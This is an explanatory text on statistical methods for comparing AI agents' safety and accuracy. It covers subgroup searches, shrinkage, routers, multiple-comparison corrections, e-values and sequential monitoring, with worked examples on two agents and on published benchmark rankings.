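Repairing a system's weak spot is sometimes better than switching to another system. Takahashi, Yamauchi and colleagues (2024), in *Realized Stochastic Volatility Models with Skew-t Distributions*, added data on price movements within each day to models of stock-market volatility. This improved forecasts for both the Dow Jones and the Nikkei 225 over the main sample. During the COVID-19 period, the advantage persisted for the Nikkei but vanished for the Dow Jones. Relaxing one restriction on how the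 models used the data improved every version's Dow Jones forecasts in that period. However, the pandemic was a single crisis, so even hundreds of daily forecasts from it are weak evidence about the next crisis.

### The dangers of searching for contexts

Evaluators often have more labels than the two in the office example. With five yes-or-no labels, such as whether the task involves email or a new customer, they can define 242 subgroups by requiring "yes" or "no" for each label or ignoring it. If every subgroup test had a 5% false-alarm rate, comparing two equally safe agents would produce about 12 false findings on average.

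Many of these subgroups are too small to test. Sorting the 120 episodes by all five labels at once gives 32 cells, which average 0.6 discordant pairs and fewer than four episodes each. An exact test needs six discordant pairs. Cells this small can still produce alarming percentages, such as a 67% failure rate from two failures in three episodes. Merging them helps only if the evaluator decides how to do so before looking at the failures.

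Subgroups chosen after seeing the results are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how many others the evaluator would have considered. But if a computer does the search, the evaluator can test the whole search. The computer randomly flips the signs of the loss differences, repeats the search, and records the smallest p-value it finds. Doing this thousands of times shows how small that p-value tends to be when the agents are equally safe.

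Even a true finding is likely to be exaggerated, a problem known as *winner's bias*. Suppose that in routine episodes, B is twice as likely as A to be the one that fails in a discordant pair. With nine such pairs in 60 episodes, the expected gap is three failures, or 5 percentage points. But the exact test is significant only if the pairs split at least eight to one, an observed gap of at least 11.7 points. The result would be significant about 14% of the time, and the observed gap would then nearly always be more than twice the true one.

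### Shrinkage and fresh data

A *hierarchical model* reduces this exaggeration by treating the gaps in different contexts as related. It assumes that the true gaps vary around an average μ with a standard deviation of τ, and pulls each observed gap towards that average:

adjusted gap = μ + [τ² / (τ² + SE²)] × (observed gap − μ),

where SE is the standard error of the observed gap. The less precise the observed gap, the more the model shrinks it.

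Suppose an evaluator runs 60 episodes in each of eight languages, and each gap has a standard error of 4.8 points. If the observed gaps have a standard deviation of 6 points, most of that variation is probably noise. Subtracting the squared standard error from the observed variance gives an estimated variance in the true gaps of τ² = 36 − 23 = 13, so the model shrinks each gap's distance from the average to about 37% of its observed size. A gap observed 12 points from the average would be estimated at 4.4 points from it.

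Two contexts are too few to estimate τ, so for A and B the evaluator has to assume a value. If earlier evaluations suggested that τ is about 5 points and μ is zero, the gap in each context would shrink from 11.7 to 6.1 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 12.9 points in favour of the better agent. Under these assumptions, A still has a 96% probability of being safer in routine episodes, but its advantage may be small.

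Shrinkage has the strongest effect in contexts with few episodes, so it can make a dangerous failure in a rare context look ordinary. The evaluator should therefore also report the raw counts and an upper bound on the failure rate for each context.

The best way to check a suspicious finding is with a *confirmation set*, a fresh set of episodes for which the evaluator chooses the contexts and predicts the winner beforehand. If the true gap were 11.7 points, about 79 new episodes per context would give 80% power. If it were 6.1 points, the evaluator would need about 310 per context. Basing the sample size on the observed gap could therefore make the confirmation set much too small if the true gap is smaller.

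Splitting the original data is a poor substitute because half of the 120 episodes would contain only four or five discordant pairs per context, too few for an exact test to confirm anything.

### Why five failures in 120 is too optimistic

If the office had used A for the 60 routine episodes and B for the 60 time-pressured ones, it would have had 2 + 3 = 5 failures, compared with 12 for either agent alone. But this comparison uses the same episodes to choose the agent for each context and to evaluate that choice.

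Choosing the winner in each context after seeing the results makes any pair of agents look better. Suppose A and B were equally safe in each context and each context still had nine discordant pairs. Picking the agent that did better in each context would give about 9.5 failures on average instead of 12, but it would not reduce failures on new tasks.

The usual remedy is *cross-validation*, in which the evaluator repeatedly sets some episodes aside, chooses the agents using the rest, and counts failures in the episodes set aside. Here, leaving out each episode in turn still gives five failures, because leaving out any one doesn't change which agent does better in either context. Cross-validation is roughly accurate on average across many evaluations, but people are most likely to notice the ones with unusually large gaps. It also gives no protection if the evaluator used all the data to pick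 time pressure from a list of possible contexts. The evaluator would have to repeat that search each time without the episodes set aside.

The adjusted gap of 6.1 points gives a more cautious estimate of about 8 failures in 120. This estimate depends on the assumed value of τ, so new data are still needed. In a fair test, the evaluator fixes the rule first, then runs it and each agent alone on new episodes. Only the time-pressured episodes matter when comparing the rule with A, because the rule uses A for all the routine ones. If the agents' answers vary from run to run, the evaluator should use the same run of A on the routine episodes for both the rule and A alone, to avoid adding noise.

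### Routing requests between models

AI companies already use software called a *router* to choose a model for each request. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry among the commercial products that do this. Most routers predict the quality and cost of each model's answer. Some routers choose between safety filters. SafeRoute, for example, sends difficult inputs to a large filter and the rest to a small one.

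A router can also keep the error rate within a fixed limit. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) tests a method that sends each multiple-choice question either to a small model or to one that reasons at length and uses more computation. The router met every target error rate and used 12 to 19% less computation than random assignment needed to reach the same error rate. Random assignment is a useful baseline because a router can achieve a low error rate simply by using the better model often. However, a limit on the average error rate may still allow many errors in a rare context.

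Safety depends on how severe a failure would be as well as how likely it is. *RADE* (2026) argues that routers should consider both, and should be able to pass a task to a stronger model after the first one has started, for example when evidence that looked sufficient at the beginning turns out to conflict. The decision rule above doesn't cover such handoffs, because it uses only what is known before either system responds. An evaluator would have to test the whole process, including when handoffs happen, since a handoff after an agent has deleted a file is too late.

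Long conversations raise a similar problem. According to *MultiTurnRoute*, existing single-request routers treat each request in isolation. If a router switches from A to B at turn 7, B has to continue a conversation that A helped write. Tests in which each agent completed whole episodes alone don't show how safely B would continue from A's turns.

The router will also mislabel some tasks. At the observed rates, mislabelling 10% of routine tasks and 10% of urgent ones would raise the failure rate of the A-and-B rule from 4.2% to 5.3%. Users could make this worse by calling every task urgent to get faster service, which would send routine work to B, the less safe agent for it. *False Floors* (2026) warns that evaluations of safety routing fail under *distribution shift*, when the requests in use differ from those in the test. A developer who adopts a router therefore needs to keep checking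 a sample of tasks in each context after release, including some that the router sends at random to the other agent. Without those random assignments, the developer couldn't tell whether the better agent for a context had changed.

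## Comparing many systems and testing repeatedly

Most developers have more than two agents to choose from, and they may also keep comparing agents after release. Both situations involve many comparisons, and the risk of a false alarm grows with each test.

### The pairs behind a ranking

A ranking of nine models implies 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairwise comparisons, but false differences can appear with as few as four models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19.2% of runs. The Bonferroni correction reduced that to 4.2%.

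The *Holm correction* gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that is not significant. In July 2026 *evalci* applied it to published scores for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. The models, all now dated, ranged from Llama 3 8B at 69.4% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9%. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs:

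| Higher-ranked model | Next model down | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 |

An ordinary two-sample test gives each of these gaps a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.03, so without the correction all eight would have counted as real. But the result probably makes the ranking look less certain than it is, because the models' answers to individual questions were not public, which ruled out a paired test. If pairing halved the variance, as Wang's rule suggests for models of similar accuracy, all three gaps would be more than three standard errors wide and would survive the correction. A worse problem is that the original table doesn't show whether every model ran under the same set-up. With gaps of about a point, differences in set-up could matter more than sampling noise.

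Mandujano Reyes had the individual answers of six small open models to the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Pairing the answers by question reduced the standard error of the difference between two models from about 1.6 to 1.3 points. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. No two neighbours in the ranking differed significantly, even before correction. One of the three remaining differences narrowly missed the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0033 under a second reasonable method, a regression model with terms for subject and question, which gave a p-value of 0.0034.

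A ranking can show this uncertainty by giving each model an interval of possible ranks. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) computes these intervals by counting. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models shown to be better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number shown to be worse. Applied to the three surviving differences, this rule places the top model anywhere from first to fourth, the bottom model anywhere from third to sixth, and the two middle models anywhere from first to sixth.

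The correction has to cover every pair even if the evaluator reports only neighbours in the ranking, because the results determine which models are neighbours. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) computes Bonferroni intervals for all 496 pairs in a pool of 32 models tested on AIME, a mathematics competition. The correction therefore stays valid for any subset of models that the researchers pick afterwards, but it raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to about 3.9 standard errors. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and if their results varied as much as those of A and B over 120 episodes, correcting for all 36 would raise the gap needed for significance from 6.9 to 11.3 points.

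### Does anything beat the baseline?

Often nobody needs a full ranking. Suppose a developer writes 20 new safety prompts for an agent and wants to know whether any works better than the current one. If none does, and the developer tests each with a one-sided test at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly better, assuming the 20 results are independent.

The economist Halbert White published a test for this situation, the *reality check*, in 2000. Let *g*ₖ be the average reduction in loss from switching to alternative *k*. The statistic is the best result among all the alternatives,

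*V* = max over *k* of √*n* *g*ₖ.

To estimate how large *V* tends to be by luck, the evaluator resamples the items many times, or blocks of items if they are dependent. In each new sample, the evaluator subtracts each alternative's original observed advantage from its resampled advantage, to simulate a case where no alternative has a real advantage, and records the largest difference. The p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as large as *V*. The evaluator resamples each item together with all the alternatives' results on it, so the test accounts for the correlation between them. Twenty nearly identical prompts therefore count as little more than one, whereas Bonferroni corrects for all 20.

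The reality check can miss a good alternative when the test also includes bad ones. Its hypothesis is that no alternative is better than the baseline, which allows some to be much worse, but the resampling treats them all as exactly equal to it. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) explains that the correct distribution depends on how many alternatives really tie with the baseline. A prompt tested alone needs to be 1.645 standard errors better than the baseline to pass. Adding 19 others raises that threshold to about 2.8 if the results are independent and equally noisy, even if all 19 are much worse than the baseline.

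Hansen's 2005 refinement, the *test for superior predictive ability*, divides each advantage by its standard error, so that an alternative with erratic results can't dominate the maximum. It also stops treating an alternative as equal to the baseline once it is more than √(2 ln ln *n*) standard errors worse (about 2 for 1,000 items), so prompts that do much worse than the baseline barely affect the threshold.

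Both tests establish only that at least one alternative beats the baseline. A stepwise version by Romano and Wolf returns the set of alternatives that do. The *Module Reference* for arch, a Python library, describes software for it. The evaluator has to choose the baseline without looking at the results, because using the worst performer would make almost anything look like an improvement.

### The model confidence set

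When there is no natural baseline, the evaluator can ask which systems might be the best. The previous section applied the model confidence set to one context at a time, and the same method works on all the losses together. The evaluator tests whether the systems on the list are equally good, drops the worst one if the test rejects equality, and repeats until the test no longer rejects it.

Running this many tests doesn't make errors accumulate. Suppose two systems tie for best and seven are worse. With enough data, the rule drops the seven worse ones first. One of the two best can be wrongly dropped only once they are the only ones left, and then the test wrongly rejects their equality at most 5% of the time. If it doesn't reject, the procedure ends.

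The test and the dropping rule must match. A test can show that some system is worse without identifying which one, just as the joint test on agents A and B didn't identify the context. Hansen and colleagues therefore drop the system whose excess loss produced the test statistic. The rule and the statistic are easy to mismatch. Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) report in a correction that a programming error had combined the intended dropping rule with a different statistic in a simulation study and an application to inflation forecasts.

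Each system also gets a p-value, which is the largest p-value from any test up to the point where the rule would drop that system. If the first three tests give 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02, the third system to be dropped gets a p-value of 0.04. At a 3% level, the procedure would stop at the second test and keep that system.

A weak test leaves a long list because it fails to reject equality at an early stage. Hansen and colleagues consider this a strength, since the length of the list shows how well the data could distinguish the candidates. In one application, they started with 25 regressions meant to explain US interest rates from 1979 to 2006. The procedure kept only regressions that included the previous period's rate, but it couldn't determine which measure of economic activity belonged in them. If a customer compares nine chatbots and all nine remain on the list, the customer has a good reason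 to choose by price.

As with any finding of no difference, a long list of "best" models is not evidence that they are equally safe. A developer who advertises that a model is "in the set of best models" may be benefiting from a test too small to tell the models apart.

### Looking at results as they arrive

An evaluator who tests at the 5% level on five equally spaced occasions, and stops at the first significant result, raises a false alarm about 14% of the time. With ten such tests the rate is nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson, a medical statistician, calculated that using a threshold of 1.07% for each of the ten tests would return the overall rate to 5%. That works if the evaluator fixes the number and timing of the tests in advance, which is normal in a drug trial but less common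 with a dashboard that updates every hour.

Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Even with a correction for the 30 one-sided comparisons, the exact McNemar test wrongly found at least one model more accurate than another in 30% of runs, and the usual paired test did so in 51%. With a single planned check, the error rate for these standard tests was below 4%. If the items are independent and the number of checks is unlimited, repeated testing is certain to produce a false positive eventually.

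### Betting against a hypothesis

One way to allow unlimited looks is to measure evidence as winnings. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that agent A is safer than agent B. Before each episode, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth. If only B fails, the gambler wins the stake, and if only A fails, the gambler loses it. Nothing happens if both or neither fail. With *d* as A's loss minus B's, the wealth after *n* episodes is

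*W*ₙ = (1 − λ*d*₁) × (1 − λ*d*₂) × … × (1 − λ*d*ₙ).

If A is no safer than B, the expected value of *d* is zero or more, so each factor is at most 1 on average and the gambler can't expect to profit. *Ville's inequality*, a result from 1939, then limits the chance of ever becoming rich:

P(*W* reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α.

The evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every episode and report that A is safer as soon as it reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. To test whether either agent is safer, the evaluator runs two bets, one on each agent, and waits for the wealth from either bet to reach 40.

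The wealth at any moment is an *e-value*. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A large e-value is strong evidence against the hypothesis, unlike a large p-value.

In the 60 routine episodes, B alone failed in eight and A alone failed in one. With λ = 0.5, the final wealth is 1.5⁸ × 0.5 = 12.8, below the threshold of 20, although the one-sided exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.02. The order of the failures doesn't affect the final wealth, but it can affect the conclusion. If A's failure came last, the wealth would have reached 25.6 just before it, and an evaluator tracking the wealth could have stopped there or continued testing and kept the finding.

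The stake, λ, has to be chosen before the result it applies to is known. Small stakes gain slowly, and large ones lose too much on a single bad result. Khosravi and Huo split the money among five gamblers, with stakes from 3% to 50%, and use their average wealth. This protects against a bad choice of λ, but evidence accumulates slowly here, and the e-value for the routine episodes is only 4.4.

The guarantee for an average over a fixed test set also requires the evaluator to run the episodes in random order. Suppose the question is whether A is safer over both kinds of episode together, and the routine ones come first. The evaluator might stop when the gambler has 25.6 and never reach the time-pressured episodes, which would have cancelled A's lead. After all 120 episodes, the gambler has only 0.075, having lost over 90% of the money.

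### Two baseball forecasters over 25,165 games

A *confidence sequence* applies this idea to intervals. The evaluator bets against every possible value of the average difference and, after each observation, forms an interval from the values whose bets have not made a large profit. With 95% probability, every one of these intervals contains the true average difference at the time of its observation.

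*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) compares the win probabilities that the website FiveThirtyEight published for 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019 with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds. After the last game, FiveThirtyEight's average Brier score was higher than that of the betting odds by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 (95% interval), so the odds were more accurate. The e-value against the hypothesis that the odds were no better was 2,979.

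The evidence that FiveThirtyEight did worse than the odds is strong, but the difference is small. A forecaster who gave both teams a 50% chance in every game did worse than the odds by 0.007 to 0.011. Judging by the midpoints of the intervals, FiveThirtyEight's shortfall was less than a fifth of that.

Choe and Ramdas estimate the average of the expected differences at each step, given everything that had happened before it. They don't assume that the difference stayed constant or that the games were independent. That average suits baseball forecasts but, as explained earlier, not the steps of an agent's run, so an evaluator of agents should place one bet per run.

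### What continuous monitoring costs

A confidence sequence has to be wider than an ordinary interval, because it must be right at every moment. Choe and Ramdas give a formula for the simplest case. If the standard deviation σ of a loss difference is known and the data behave roughly like a bell curve, the half-width after *n* items is

(σ/*n*) × √{(*n* + ρ) × ln[(*n* + ρ)/(α²ρ)]}.

The evaluator sets the constant ρ beforehand to make the interval narrowest at a chosen number of items. The best value of ρ is about 12% of that number.

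| Plan | Width relative to one fixed test | Items needed for the same width | Interval for A and B after 120 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned look | 1 | 1 | ±6.9 points |
| Ten planned looks at 1.07% | 1.30 | 1.7 | ±9.0 points |
| Unlimited looks, narrowest at 120 episodes | 1.55 | 2.4 | ±10.7 points |
| Unlimited looks, narrowest at 1,200 episodes | 1.94 | 3.8 | ±13.5 points |

The interval can be wider with real data, because nobody knows σ in advance. A version that assumes only that each loss difference lies between −1 and 1 would give ±28 points for A and B, which is useless. Choe and Ramdas prefer a version that estimates the variance as the data arrive, which usually gives a much narrower interval.

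Monitoring lets an evaluator stop early when the answer is clear, so the width is only part of the calculation. Khosravi and Huo replayed the results of 395 language models from a public leaderboard in random order and dropped each model once it was certain whether that model belonged in the top three. This took 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation for all 395 models and 31% for the 20 highest-scoring models alone, which were harder to separate. Halfway through MMLU, the method had established half of the true pairwise differences among those 20, but it had established none on ARC-Challenge, a smaller science test.

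Unlimited looks at the data make sense for a service that somebody monitors all year. For a release decision with a fixed total of 120 episodes, one planned test is better, and a few planned looks are a reasonable compromise.

### When the better system changes

A long record raises another problem, because developers may update hosted models and customers may find new uses for them while testing continues. The evaluator's average then mixes results from periods when different systems were ahead.

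*Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses e-values to produce a list of systems that may be the best, and the list is valid at all times. In one version, a system that has dropped off the list can return if its average recovers, as some methods for forecasting wind gusts did. But averages react slowly. In one simulation, a forecaster that gets steadily worse keeps the best average until the 153rd forecast, some time after its individual forecasts have become worse than a rival's.

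Giacomini and Rossi's *fluctuation test* of 2010 uses a rolling average instead. For every window of *m* consecutive items, the evaluator computes

*F* = (sum of the loss differences in the window) / (σ̂√*m*),

where σ̂² is the long-run variance estimated from the whole record. The hypothesis is that the two systems had equal expected losses throughout. The test rejects it if the largest value of |*F*|, in any window, is above a critical value. That value has to be higher than 1.96 because the test searches for the most extreme window. It is about 2.8 for a window half as long as the record and higher for shorter windows, which give the search more places to look. A plot of *F* also shows when each system was ahead, although a significant result doesn't prove that anything changed, since a constant advantage can produce one too.

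Suppose agents A and B ran the 60 routine episodes first and then the 60 time-pressured ones. With *m* = 60 and independent episodes, *F* would go from about −2.3 to +2.3, so the fluctuation test would not find a significant difference. The conditional test found strong evidence in the same 120 episodes because it used the label for time pressure and didn't have to search for a turning point. If the two kinds of episode alternated, the rolling average would stay close to zero and the fluctuation test would miss the pattern. The conditional test would give the same result in either order.

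The fluctuation test is more useful when nobody has a label for what changed, for example after an unannounced update. But it only describes the past. If A was ahead in spring and B in autumn, the evaluator still can't tell which to use next month. If performance instead depends on a known context, such as whether there is a deadline, the evaluator can use that context to choose an agent for the next task.

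The fluctuation test works on a finished record. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) describes a method that can raise an alarm during use. It starts a new confidence sequence at every time step and reports a change when the intervals no longer share any value. With sequences at level α, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/α observations, so an evaluator who can tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 episodes would set α to 0.001.

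Test sets can become less useful over time, too. If agents A and B improved until they failed one-tenth as often, in the same pattern, 120 episodes would give about two discordant pairs instead of 18. A model may also have seen a public test's questions during training. An evaluator can check for this by writing new items of the same kind and running the old and new versions of the model on both sets. If the new version is better only on the old items, it has probably learned the test. This check requires access to the old version, so an evaluator who plans to use it should choose models whose weights can be kept, or get the developer to agree not to retire the old version.
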